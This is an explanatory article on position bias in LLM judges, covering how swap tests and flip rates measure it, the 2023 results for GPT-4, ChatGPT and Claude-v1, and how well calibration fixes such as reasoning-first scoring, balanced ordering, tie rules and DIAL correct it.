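# Position bias in LLM judges: how often verdicts change when the answers are swapped, and what corrects it

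## What is position bias in an LLM judge, and how is it measured?

Position bias is the tendency of an LLM judge to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or compares answers, usually ones that other models wrote. When a judge compares two answers, it may pick a different winner if their order is swapped.

Researchers turned to LLM judges because a program can't check the answers to many requests, such as one for a travel blog post, and human readers are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and set out its main formats. In a pairwise comparison, the judge is given a question and two answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it is given one answer and scores it, for example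 from 1 to 10. Position bias is a problem of the pairwise format, because in single-answer grading there is no second answer to swap with the first.

### Why compare in pairs at all?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that precise scoring requires a detailed standard, which is hard to write down, while comparing answers is easier and gives more consistent results. Zheng and colleagues add that grading answers one at a time can miss small differences, and that the grades may shift when the judge model changes. But the number of comparisons grows quickly, from 45 pairings per question with ten models to 4,950 with a hundred.

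The gain in accuracy is less clear than the argument suggests. In the 2023 tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of non-tied first-turn votes in either format. With ties included, agreement was 66% for pairwise comparison and 60% for single grades. Pairwise judging may also be easier to mislead. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested answers with planted features that appeal to a judge without improving the answer. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, absolute scores in only 9%. (Those flips came from changes to the text, with no swap of order involved.)

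Pairwise comparison is nonetheless widely used. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) describes it as central to the evaluation of generative models, together with methods such as Elo, the chess rating system that turns wins and losses into one number per player. Remeli and Hardt also found that the resulting rankings agree strongly with rankings by accuracy where a correct answer exists to check against. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses pairwise comparison in GDPval-AA v2.1, a set of 220 office-type tasks described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A panel of judges compares submissions in pairs, and the firm calculates the models' Elo ratings from the verdicts. Its AA-Briefcase benchmark applies pass-or-fail checks to each submission alone, then uses pairwise comparison for analytical quality and presentation.

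The other large use of LLM judges is in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where their verdicts replace human labels for which of two answers a model should learn to prefer. Position bias is then recorded in the training data as a preference about quality. It adds noise to the labels when the answer order is random, but if one model's answers always come first, a bias towards the first position gives that model an unearned advantage.

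### What a flip looks like

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 two responses in one prompt and asked it to score each. Response 1, shown first, got 9 and Response 2 got 7. When they swapped the order, Response 2 got 9 and Response 1 got 7. The response shown first scored higher both times, even though the prompt told GPT-4 not to let the order affect its judgment. The example also shows that asking for scores doesn't prevent position bias when both answers are in the same prompt.

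When swapping the answers changes a judge's verdict, its written reasons can change too. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two lists of business etiquette for Japan, one by GPT-3.5 and one by Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot. GPT-4 preferred whichever list came first, calling it more detailed and wider in range. It cited the GPT-3.5 list's advice on dress code in one order and the Vicuna list's advice on titles and eye contact in the other. Each explanation is plausible on its own, so a reader who saw only one order would have no reason to suspect position bias.

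### The swap test and its counts

The swap test checks for position bias by showing the judge the same pair of answers twice, once in each order, and comparing the verdicts. A stable judge that answers "A" the first time should answer "B" the second, because the answer it prefers has moved. A tie should stay a tie, according to *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in model responses. A judge that answers "A" both times has flipped, meaning it chose a different answer each time.

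Suppose a researcher runs the swap test on N pairs, with no ties. Call the number of pairs on which the same answer wins in both orders c. Call the number on which the first-shown answer wins in both orders p, for primacy, a lean towards the first-shown answer. Call the number on which the last-shown answer wins in both orders r, for recency, a lean towards the last-shown answer. Then:

- Consistency = c / N
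- Flip rate = (p + r) / N, which is 1 minus consistency
- First-shown pick rate = (c + 2p) / 2N, the share of all verdicts that go to the answer displayed first

Consistency and flip rate measure how often order matters. The first-shown pick rate measures the net direction, and 50% means no net lean.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, proposed another measure of direction, preference fairness. Some earlier studies had looked only at the inconsistent pairs and asked what share of them leaned each way. That treats a judge with two flips in a hundred, both towards the first answer, as totally biased. Shi and colleagues weight each share by its count:

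raw score = r × r/(p + r) − p × p/(p + r)

They then rescale the result so that −1 means the judge always picks the first-shown answer and +1 means it always picks the last-shown one. The raw score, (r² − p²)/(p + r), simplifies to r − p, so for two answers preference fairness is (r − p)/N.

A hypothetical judge compares 100 pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders. It picks the same answer both times on 60 pairs, the first-shown answer both times on 30, and the second-shown answer both times on 10. Its consistency is 60% and its flip rate is 40%. It picks the first-shown answer once on each of the 60 consistent pairs, because the winner is shown first in only one of the two orders, and twice on each of the 30 pairs where it always picks the first-shown answer. That makes 60 + 60 = 120 first-shown picks out of 200 verdicts, or 60%. Its preference fairness is (10 − 30)/100 = −0.2.

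Another judge is also consistent on 60 pairs, but its 40 flips split 20 and 20 between the two positions. It has the same flip rate as the first judge but no net lean. The table compares both judges with two extreme cases.

| | Flips split 30/10 | Flips split 20/20 | Fair coin (on average) | Always picks first-shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 60% | 60% | 50% | 0% |
| Flip rate | 40% | 40% | 50% | 100% |
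| First-shown pick rate | 60% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Preference fairness | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Some studies report only the distance of the pick rate from 50%. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), for example, defines position bias as |P(A wins) − 0.5|, where A is the first slot. The 30/10 judge would score 0.10, and so would a judge that favored the other slot equally, because the absolute value removes the direction of the bias. Without ties, the score also implies a minimum flip rate, so a pick rate of 60% requires at least 20 flips in 100 pairs.

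None of these counts measures accuracy. If one answer in a pair is correct and the judge flips, exactly one of its two verdicts is right, as *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out, so a flip alone does not show that either order is less accurate. A consistent judge can be wrong in both orders. The plain swap test also does not separate the effect of an answer's position from the effect of its label, since the first answer is usually labelled "Assistant A". Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants to check, and found that the bias of Claude-v1, a 2023 model, was partly towards the name.

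### What ties do to the numbers

A tie in both orders counts as consistent, so a judge that called every pair a tie would be 100% consistent but useless. A win that becomes a tie after the swap is harder to classify.

Measures of position bias differ in how they treat a pair of verdicts in which the judge prefers one answer in one order and declares a tie in the other. Wang and colleagues record each verdict as a win, tie or loss for a given answer, and their conflict rate counts any difference between the two verdicts as a flip. Zheng and colleagues report consistency, bias towards the first answer, bias towards the second and formatting errors as shares that add up to 100%, but do not specify which share includes such a pair. The first-shown pick rate excludes ties from the denominator, so the pair contributes one verdict instead of two. Preference fairness counts every inconsistent pair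 as either primacy or recency, so the researcher has to choose one for this pair.

*BayesJudge* (2026) avoids the forced choice by setting ties aside and sorting the order-sensitive cases into those where the judge always picks the first answer, those where it always picks the second, and the rest. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a set of text summaries, it picked whichever answer came second in 794 of 908 such cases and whichever came first in only one, which shows a strong recency bias.

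A study can also forbid ties. Shi and colleagues use two modes, one with two options and one that adds a tie. When answers are nearly equal, a judge that can't call a tie has to pick a winner on little evidence, so flip rates from the two modes are not directly comparable.

### Separating noise from bias

A judge that picks the winner by a fair coin toss chooses the first-shown answer 50% of the time, so it has no position bias. Its verdict still flips on 50% of pairs when the answers are swapped. The flip rate therefore includes both random variation between runs and any real effect of position.

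Noise alone, though, can produce an expected flip rate of at most 50% when the judge must pick a winner. If a judge ignores position and picks a given answer in a pair with probability q in either order, two independent verdicts disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which peaks at 50% when q = ½. A rate well above 50% on a large sample therefore shows systematic position bias. If the judge may call ties, the limit rises to two thirds, the rate for a judge that picks among three verdicts at random. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts from Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 76.2% of 1,120 pairs, which is too many for chance to explain whether or not ties are allowed.

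When the flip rate is below 50%, the split of the flips between the first and last positions helps show whether a judge favors one of them. The invented judge's 40 flips split 30 to 10. If each flip were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would turn up only about twice in a thousand tries, so the judge favors one position. A split of 20 to 20 is harder to interpret. It could be noise, or the judge could strongly favor the first answer on coding questions and the last on essays, with the two biases cancelling in the total.

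Running the same prompt several times helps separate position bias from random variation. If the judge gives the same verdict every time the prompt is identical, but a different one when the answers are swapped, position is the cause. Shi and colleagues measure this consistency as repetition stability: for each prompt, they take the share of runs that gave the most common verdict, then average over prompts. A score of 1 means perfect repeatability. They used three runs, for which a judge choosing between two answers at random would average 0.75, because all three verdicts would match in a quarter of cases and split two to one in the rest. Most of their judges scored well above that, so they treat the bias they measured as real.

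The stability score must be converted before it can be compared with a flip rate. With three runs and two options, the chance that two runs on the same input disagree is twice the difference between 1 and the score, so a stability of 0.95 corresponds to 10% disagreement from noise alone. For that judge, a flip rate of 12% after swapping the answers would be weak evidence of position bias, while 40% would be strong evidence.

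A judge's verdicts can vary between identical runs even at temperature zero, which should remove random sampling. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, sent judges the same pairs in the same order ten times at this setting and found per-item flip rates of 3–8% in pilot runs and 0.13% to 9.7% in the full study, depending on the judge. Ayyagari suspects rounding differences and the way cloud services batch and route requests, but did not isolate the cause.

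A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable, so repeatability alone doesn't show that a judge is fair. Norman and colleagues found a milder case in Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Its test-retest reliability was 0.992, but its position bias was 0.192, the largest among the 21 judges they tested.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, uses "flip rate" for the share of repeated trials that went against the majority verdict, with the order of the answers shuffled between trials. This rate is lower than the rate at which two trials disagree. For example, if 14% of trials on a pair go against the majority, two random trials disagree about 24% of the time. Because the order was shuffled, the flip rate also includes both noise and position effects, so it can't replace a swap test or repeated trials in a fixed order.

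## How often did judges change their verdict in the first measurements of 2023?

Several research groups noticed position bias in May and June 2023. Many used the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 questions on which GPT-4 scores a chatbot's answers against those of a reference model. *QLoRA* (2023), a paper on cheaper fine-tuning, reported that GPT-4 gave higher scores to the system that came first in its prompt. *Orca* (2023), on training a model from GPT-4's explanations, reported the same bias. *Orca* followed the Vicuna setup and always put the reference model first, so the bias probably lowered the Orca model's scores.

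Wang and colleagues first posted their paper in May 2023 and published it at the ACL conference in 2024. Zheng and colleagues posted theirs in June 2023. Both groups swapped the order of the answers and counted how often the judge's verdict changed.

### From 2 wins to 66

Wang and colleagues used the 80 Vicuna questions to compare Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT and with Alpaca-13B, a weaker open chatbot. GPT-4 and ChatGPT served as judges, so in one comparison ChatGPT was rating its own answers. The researchers prompted each judge to write two scores from 1 to 10 on the first line, followed by an explanation.

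| Judge | Vicuna-13B against | Vicuna's win rate, shown first | Vicuna's win rate, shown second | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

With ChatGPT as judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 2 of the 80 questions when Vicuna's answers came first and on 66 when they came second, so a researcher who ran only one order could have reported either result. The second result is the source of the paper's best-known figure, that Vicuna could win "66 over 80" queries.

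The win counts also show which way the verdicts moved. Each flip can add or remove at most one Vicuna win. ChatGPT flipped on 66 pairs in that comparison, and Vicuna gained 64 wins when its answer was shown second, so at least 64 of the flips favoured the answer shown second. Against Alpaca, ChatGPT flipped on 42 pairs and Vicuna gained 42 wins, so every flip favoured the answer shown second.

GPT-4's bias was weaker and favoured the answer shown first. Vicuna's wins against ChatGPT fell from 41 to 19 when its answers were shown second. Against Alpaca, Vicuna won 74 questions in either order, although GPT-4 changed its verdict on four questions.

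ChatGPT changed 82.5% of its verdicts, well above the two-thirds limit for random variation. GPT-4 changed 46.3%, which is below that limit, but Vicuna would very rarely lose 22 wins by chance alone if the judge favored neither position.

### Two answers from the same model

Zheng and colleagues deliberately gave their judges a hard test. They took the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench, their benchmark of two-turn conversations, and had GPT-3.5 answer each one twice. Because the same model wrote both answers, they were very similar, and sometimes even a human couldn't tell which was better. The default prompt told the judge to compare the answers, explain briefly, and then choose A, B or a tie.

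| Judge | Consistency | Flips towards first-shown | Flips towards last-shown | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

All three judges leaned towards the first answer. Even GPT-4, the most consistent, favored the first answer in 24 of the 28 cases where its verdict changed, and the second in the other 4. If each case were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about twice in ten thousand sets of 28.

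Zheng and colleagues then varied the prompt. They renamed the assistants in one version, requested two scores instead of a winner in another, and shortened a third by removing several instructions, including those to avoid position bias and to explain before giving a verdict. The table shows how consistent the judges were with each version.

| Judge | Default | Assistants renamed | Scores instead of a winner | Shortened |
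|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 66.2% | 51.2% | 62.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 51.2% | 55.0% | 38.8% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 56.2% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Renaming the assistants more than doubled Claude-v1's consistency, so part of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". Its remaining flips also changed direction, with Claude-v1 now favoring the last-shown answer in 28.7% of pairs and the first-shown in 11.2%.

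Vicuna-13B, also tested as a judge, was consistent on only 15.0% of pairs and gave unusable output on 22.5%. Renaming the assistants in the prompt barely changed its consistency (16.2%) but reversed which position it favored. With the default names, it favored the first answer shown in 53.8% of pairs and the last in 8.8%. After renaming, it favored the first in 12.5% and the last in 40.0%.

With the shortened prompt, GPT-4 gave two fewer consistent verdicts out of 80, and GPT-3.5 gave six fewer. GPT-4's drop is too small to show that the missing instructions had been helping.

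GPT-4 also did better than the other two judges on a larger sample. Zheng and colleagues ran the judges on about 3,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and counted each flip as a tie. GPT-4 and the human voter both named a winner on 63% of the votes, compared with 51% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for Claude. The team took this as a sign that GPT-4 has less position bias, although the figures don't separate flips from ties that the judges called deliberately.

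### Close pairs and open questions

Both studies found more flips when the two answers were close in quality. In Wang and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-4 flipped on 37 pairs when judging Vicuna against ChatGPT and on 4 when judging Vicuna against the weaker Alpaca. They also found that the order strongly affected GPT-4's verdicts when the two answers' scores differed by one point or less, but that the verdicts were relatively stable when the scores differed by three points or more.

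This could happen even if the bias is the same size on every pair. Suppose a judge adds b points to whichever answer comes first, and answer X deserves g points more than answer Y. X leads by g + b when shown first and by g − b when shown second, so the winner changes whenever b is larger than g. In GPT-4's 9-to-7 flip, described earlier, g is 0 and b is 2. If g were 4 and b were still 2, X would win by 6 points when shown first and by 2 when shown second. The bias would not show up in the flip rate, even though swapping the answers moved the scores as much as before.

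The score gap is also an imperfect measure of quality, because it comes from scores that position bias has already affected. Zheng and colleagues varied quality more directly, by having GPT-4 compare GPT-3.5's answers with those of three other models:

| GPT-3.5 against | GPT-4's consistency | Flips towards first-shown | Flips towards last-shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 67.5% | 23.8% | 8.8% |
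| Vicuna-13B | 73.8% | 23.8% | 2.5% |
| LLaMA-13B | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

When GPT-4 graded the models' answers one at a time, out of 10, GPT-3.5 averaged 7.94, Vicuna-13B 6.39, and LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training, 2.61. With LLaMA-13B that far behind, GPT-4 changed its verdict on one of 80 pairs. Consistency differed little between the closer pairs. It was 65.0% when GPT-4 compared two GPT-3.5 answers and 73.8% when it compared GPT-3.5 with Vicuna-13B, a difference of seven questions.

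Consistency also varied with the subject of the question. GPT-4 was consistent on 86% of pairs in both maths and coding, 78% in extracting information from a text, 76% in reasoning and 68% in roleplay. Consistency fell to 44% on science and technology questions, 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities. On humanities questions, GPT-4 chose the first-shown answer in both orders on 60% of pairs, more often than it kept its verdict. Zheng and colleagues don't name the judge for these figures, but the averages match GPT-4's results pooled over five prompts, the four above and one with worked examples. Each subject has only ten questions.

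The high figure for maths is weak evidence of accuracy. In a separate test, GPT-4 with the default prompt judged answers to ten maths questions in both orders and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments.

### The same judge, leaning opposite ways

In both studies, GPT-4 leaned towards the answer shown first. ChatGPT, which Zheng and colleagues call GPT-3.5, leaned heavily towards the second answer in Wang and colleagues' test but heavily towards the first in Zheng and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues' released code specifies the version as gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, and Zheng and colleagues list theirs as gpt-3.5-turbo.

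The tests differed in several ways at once. They used different questions, and Wang and colleagues compared answers from different models, while Zheng and colleagues compared two answers from the same model. Wang and colleagues asked the judge for scores first and then reasons, and labelled the answers "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2". Zheng and colleagues asked for reasons first and then a winner, and used the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B".

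Each group also tried the other's output format. In an appendix to an earlier version of their paper, Wang and colleagues kept the same pairs of models but asked the judge to name a winner or declare a tie. The table shows those results beside those from Zheng and colleagues, with the position each judge favored in brackets.

| Study | Judge | Flip rate when naming a winner | Flip rate when giving scores |
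|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Vicuna against ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 57.5% (first) | 46.3% (first) |
| Wang and colleagues, Vicuna against ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 43.8% (first) | 82.5% (second) |
| Zheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 against itself | GPT-4 | 35.0% (first) | 48.8% (first) |
| Zheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 against itself | GPT-3.5 | 51.2% (first) | 45.0% (first) |

In Wang and colleagues' appendix, changing the format was enough to reverse which position ChatGPT favored. When ChatGPT named a winner, it favored the first answer: Vicuna won 67.5% of the time when shown first and 45.8% when shown second. This is the closest either group came to isolating a cause. The published version gives a flip rate of 50.0% for this format, instead of 43.8%, and does not report which position ChatGPT favored.

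Output format can't be the whole explanation, though. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for scores, it still favoured whichever answer came first in 33.8% of pairs, and whichever came second in 11.2%. In Wang and colleagues' test, ChatGPT flipped more often when giving scores than when naming a winner, while GPT-4 flipped less often. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite for both models.

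The place of the explanation may also account for the reversal. When Zheng and colleagues shortened their prompt so that it no longer asked for an explanation first, GPT-3.5 leaned even more towards the first answer, by 57.5% to 3.8%. But that prompt still asked for a winner, while Wang and colleagues asked for scores with no explanation before them. Zheng and colleagues did not report a test of that combination, so the reversal may depend on it, on the answers being compared, or on both.

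GPT-3.5's preference also shifted to the second answer when Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which reanalyzes data from an earlier study of whether models prefer model-written text, includes two runs in which GPT-3.5 made the same comparison of film summaries on the same day. It chose the first-listed summary 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other, so a single run is weak evidence that the model consistently favors one position.

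GPT-4's flip rate also differed between the studies, even when the two models being compared were apparently the same. It flipped on 46.3% of pairs when Wang and colleagues compared Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT, and on about 26% when Zheng and colleagues compared Vicuna-13B with GPT-3.5. The studies used different questions and prompts. Vicuna's answers may also have differed, because Zheng and colleagues had trained their version on more data than the first release used.

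### Small samples and retired judges

Each flip rate in these studies was measured on 80 questions. GPT-4's consistency of 65.0% therefore has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 75%, and the figures for individual subjects are much less certain. Wang and colleagues tested two judges. Zheng and colleagues tested three in detail and a fourth, Vicuna-13B, more briefly. Neither group reported how often a judge changed its verdict when given the same prompt again in the same order, so random variation accounts for an unknown share of the flips.

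Neither group tested what causes the bias, and Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation. Zheng and colleagues suspect that it comes from the training data or from the models' left-to-right design, which makes a model process the first answer without access to the second, though it can use the first when processing the second. A fixed preference for the first position would not be enough to explain ChatGPT's results, because its preference changed with the prompt.

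Newer models have long since replaced these judges. Anthropic retired its Claude 1 models on November 6, 2024, according to its *Model deprecations*, and requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which came after GPT-4, on January 14, 2027. The 2023 percentages describe those models under those prompts, so a researcher who uses a newer judge has to measure that judge's flip rate.

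## Do the calibration fixes work?

Telling the judge to ignore the order of the answers is the easiest fix, but it does little. Both 2023 prompts included such an instruction, and the judges still changed verdicts when the answers were swapped. When Zheng and colleagues removed it along with several other instructions, GPT-4's consistency barely changed.

In *CalibraEval*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to ignore the answers' order to the prompts of six judges. They swapped the answers' positions and labels and measured how well each judge agreed with itself, using Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does but can compare more than two sets of verdicts. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the average kappa fell for five of the six judges, including ChatGPT (from 40.7 to 35.0) and GPT-4o (from 78.1 to 77.6). It rose by less than one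 point for Llama-3.1-8B. The added text also told the judges to ignore length, so the instruction about order may not be the only cause of the falls.

### Reasons first, both orders, and human help

Wang and colleagues proposed three corrections that build on each other. In Multiple Evidence Calibration (MEC), the judge writes its reasons before scoring both answers. The original prompt asked for the scores first, but a language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the scores can't influence them. The judge does this k times, with enough randomness for the reasons to vary, and MEC averages each answer's scores. Wang and colleagues mostly used k = 3.

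Balanced Position Calibration (BPC) repeats the procedure with the answers swapped. If Sᵢ is an answer's score in run i when shown first, and S′ᵢ is its score in run i when shown second, then:

final score = (S₁ + … + Sₖ + S′₁ + … + S′ₖ) / 2k

The answer with the higher final score wins. In GPT-4's 9-to-7 flip, described earlier, each answer got 9 once and 7 once. Both would average 8, so the pair would become a tie.

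Human-in-the-loop calibration sends the least settled pairs to people. Each of the 2k runs gives a win, tie or loss for a particular answer, and the entropy of these verdicts measures how much they disagree:

entropy = −(p_win log p_win + p_tie log p_tie + p_loss log p_loss)

Each p is the share of runs with that verdict. With six runs and natural logarithms, six identical verdicts give an entropy of 0, a 5–1 split gives 0.45 and a 3–3 split gives 0.69. Human annotators label the 20% of pairs with the highest entropy, and their majority verdict replaces the judge's.

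Wang and colleagues tested these corrections on the 80 Vicuna questions, comparing answers from Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT. Three people labelled every pair as a win, tie or loss, and their majority verdict was the reference. The table shows how often each method matched that verdict, its Cohen's kappa, and the cost of judging all 80 pairs.

| Method | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 kappa | GPT-4 cost | ChatGPT accuracy | ChatGPT kappa | ChatGPT cost |
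|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 52.7% | 0.24 | $2.00 | 44.4% | 0.06 | $0.10 |
| Reasons first, one run | 56.5% | 0.29 | $2.00 | 52.6% | 0.23 | $0.10 |
| MEC, three runs | 58.7% | 0.30 | $3.19 | 53.2% | 0.24 | $0.17 |
| MEC, six runs | 60.9% | 0.33 | $4.98 | 55.6% | 0.27 | $0.28 |
| MEC and BPC, three runs per order | 62.5% | 0.37 | $6.38 | 58.8% | 0.31 | $0.34 |
| The same, with human labels for 20% | 73.8% | 0.56 | $23.10 | 71.3% | 0.52 | $18.30 |

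Asking for the reasons before the scores added no cost and raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 8.2 points, more than half of the 14.4 points it gained from MEC and BPC together. GPT-4 gained 3.8 points from the same change, out of 9.8 in total. BPC contributed less. Three runs in each order were more accurate than six MEC runs in a single order by 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 3.2 points for ChatGPT, a difference of one to three questions.

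With the scoring prompt, MEC also cut ChatGPT's flip rate from 82.5% to 35.0%. The large drop may be specific to that prompt, because MEC lowered the rate only from 50.0% to 42.5% when ChatGPT named a winner instead. Wang and colleagues don't report GPT-4's flip rate under MEC.

BPC has no flip rate because it averages runs from both orders. Swapping the answers only exchanges the two sets of runs, which leaves the averages unchanged. Its consistency is therefore not evidence that its verdicts are right.

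### How strong is the evidence from 80 questions?

An accuracy of about 60% on 80 questions has a standard error of about 5.5 points. GPT-4's gain from MEC and BPC is eight questions. GPT-4 judged the same questions with and without these fixes, so the uncertainty of the gain depends on how many verdicts became correct and how many became incorrect, which Wang and colleagues don't report. Accuracy rose at every step for both judges, but both sets of results use the same questions and labels, so they aren't independent evidence that the fixes work.

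The three annotators also co-wrote the paper, although they saw the answers in random order. On average, each annotator matched the majority verdict 71.7% of the time. That majority included the annotator's own vote, so a fourth person would probably have matched it less often.

The human-assisted method's 73.8% accuracy can't be fairly compared with a human annotator's similar score, because the method takes the reference label for 16 of the 80 pairs, which makes those verdicts correct by definition. Using reference labels for a random 20% of pairs would give an expected accuracy of 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 62.5% = 70%. Choosing pairs by entropy therefore added about 3.8 points, or three questions. GPT-4 was right on 43 (67%) of the 64 pairs it still decided.

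For ChatGPT, the same calculation gives 67.0% accuracy when the pairs are chosen at random, compared with the reported 71.3%. Wang and colleagues also plotted a random baseline for ChatGPT and found that choosing by entropy did better. The method seems to find harder pairs, but most of the accuracy gain comes from copying the reference labels.

### Do written reasons reduce the bias?

However, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) later found, in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, that severe position bias was more common when judges wrote their reasoning before the verdict. They also found that reasoning makes a judge's probabilities more extreme. A judge that initially gives one answer a 60% chance of being better may put that close to 100% after writing out a single line of argument.

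The effect on accuracy depended on the judge and the format. The researchers combined each judge's probabilities from both orders. The table shows results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is labelled as better.

| Judge | Format | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Names a winner | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o | Scores both answers | 87.1% | 87.6% |
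| Llama-3.1-8B | Names a winner | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Scores both answers | 72.1% | 76.8% |

In the scoring format, which MEC uses, both judges did better without explanations, so ChatGPT's 8.2-point gain in 2023 is not a general rule. This comparison used only one explanation per verdict, though, while MEC averages scores from several. Averaging may restore some of the uncertainty that a single explanation removes, but Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test it.

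### The tie rule, random order and worked examples

Zheng and colleagues proposed a simpler use of the swap. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and an answer wins only if it wins both times. Otherwise the pair counts as a tie. They used this tie rule in their main experiments and described random ordering as a more aggressive alternative. Random ordering needs half as many judge calls because each pair is judged only once. Individual verdicts remain as biased as before, but over many pairs neither model benefits from being shown first more often.

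The tie rule assumes that a flip means the answers are about equally good. In *Split and Merge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared the judge's flips with the verdicts of five human experts on 80 pairs of answers. The experts' majority verdict was a tie on only nine of the 80 pairs (11.25%), and these ties had no significant link to the judge's flips (p = 0.73). With so few ties, the test could have missed a moderate link. Still, the rule can produce far more ties than people do, and it would have turned 63.6% of Llama 2's comparisons into ties.

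Flipped pairs can also contain useful information. Suppose a judge gives answer X a 90% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other. The tie rule counts this as a tie, but the average probability is 65%, which favours X. When Wang, Zhang and Choi combined Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities before choosing a verdict, its accuracy on RewardBench was 73.1%. Choosing a verdict in each order and then combining the two gave 56.7%, with half credit for ties. RewardBench has no true ties, so it favours methods that pick a winner. Combining probabilities also works only if the researcher can see them.

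Adding worked examples to the prompt raised consistency without a second call to the judge. Zheng and colleagues added three sample judgments, one in which A was better, one in which B was better and one tie. GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, and its inconsistent verdicts became almost evenly split, favoring the first answer in 10.0% of pairs and the second in 12.5%. Claude-v1's consistency rose from 23.8% to 63.7%, and GPT-3.5's from 46.2% to 55.0%.

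But GPT-4's agreement with human voters stayed about the same. The longer prompts also made each call four times as expensive, and Zheng and colleagues worried that the examples might introduce new biases, so they kept the prompt without examples as their default.

Training worked better. Vicuna-13B's consistency rose from about 16% to 65.0%, the same as GPT-4's with the default prompt, after it was trained on 20,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena to predict A, B or a tie.

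### What averaging does to the margin

Averaging over both orders removes the advantage of being shown first, but it also makes the better answer's lead look smaller. A logistic model shows why. Let s be how strongly the judge prefers answer X on its merits, and b how strongly it favours the first position. The probability that the judge picks X is then:

- σ(s + b) when X is shown first
- σ(s − b) when X is shown second

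Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. With s = 1 and b = 2, the judge picks X with probability 0.95 in one order and 0.27 in the other. The average is 0.61, while a judge with no position bias would pick X with probability 0.73. The next table keeps s at 1 and varies b. The last column assumes the two verdicts are independent.

| Position effect b | X wins when shown first | X wins when shown second | Average | Ties under the tie rule |
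|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 71% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 1.8% | 51% | 98% |

In this model the average always stays on the correct side of 50%, so the right answer still wins given enough data. But a strong position effect can make the lead too small to detect on a benchmark of ordinary size. A reported win rate of 51% could mean that the two models being compared are nearly equal, or that the judge's verdicts depended almost entirely on position.

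The tie rule discards more pairs as the bias grows and may leave few, but the bias doesn't change how often X wins among the pairs that remain. The odds of X winning both times rather than losing both times are e^(s + b) × e^(s − b) = e^(2s), so b cancels out. With s = 1, X wins 88% of the decided pairs in every row of the table.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the position effect separately instead of averaging over it. In the example above, the probabilities 0.95 and 0.27 convert back to 3 and −1 on the logistic scale. Half their sum is 1, the judge's preference on merit, and half their difference is 2, the position effect. DIAL estimates one position effect for each judge, and a score from each judge for every item, by fitting all the comparisons at once. It then uses a smaller set of human comparisons to adjust the scores towards human preferences, because a judge without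 position bias can still disagree with people.

DIAL doesn't require every pair to be judged in both orders. If the comparisons link all the items together, judging one pair in both orders is enough in principle to separate the effect of position from preference. Cai and colleagues found that DIAL still worked with unbalanced display orders, both in simulations and on three sets of human preferences. They also released more than 410,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges, collected in both orders.

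DIAL's main assumption is that a judge's position bias is equally strong on every pair. Zheng and colleagues' results by subject cast some doubt on this, because the judge strongly favoured the first answer on humanities questions but slightly favoured the last on maths. A single estimate of the bias would miss such differences.

### Changing the layout or the probabilities

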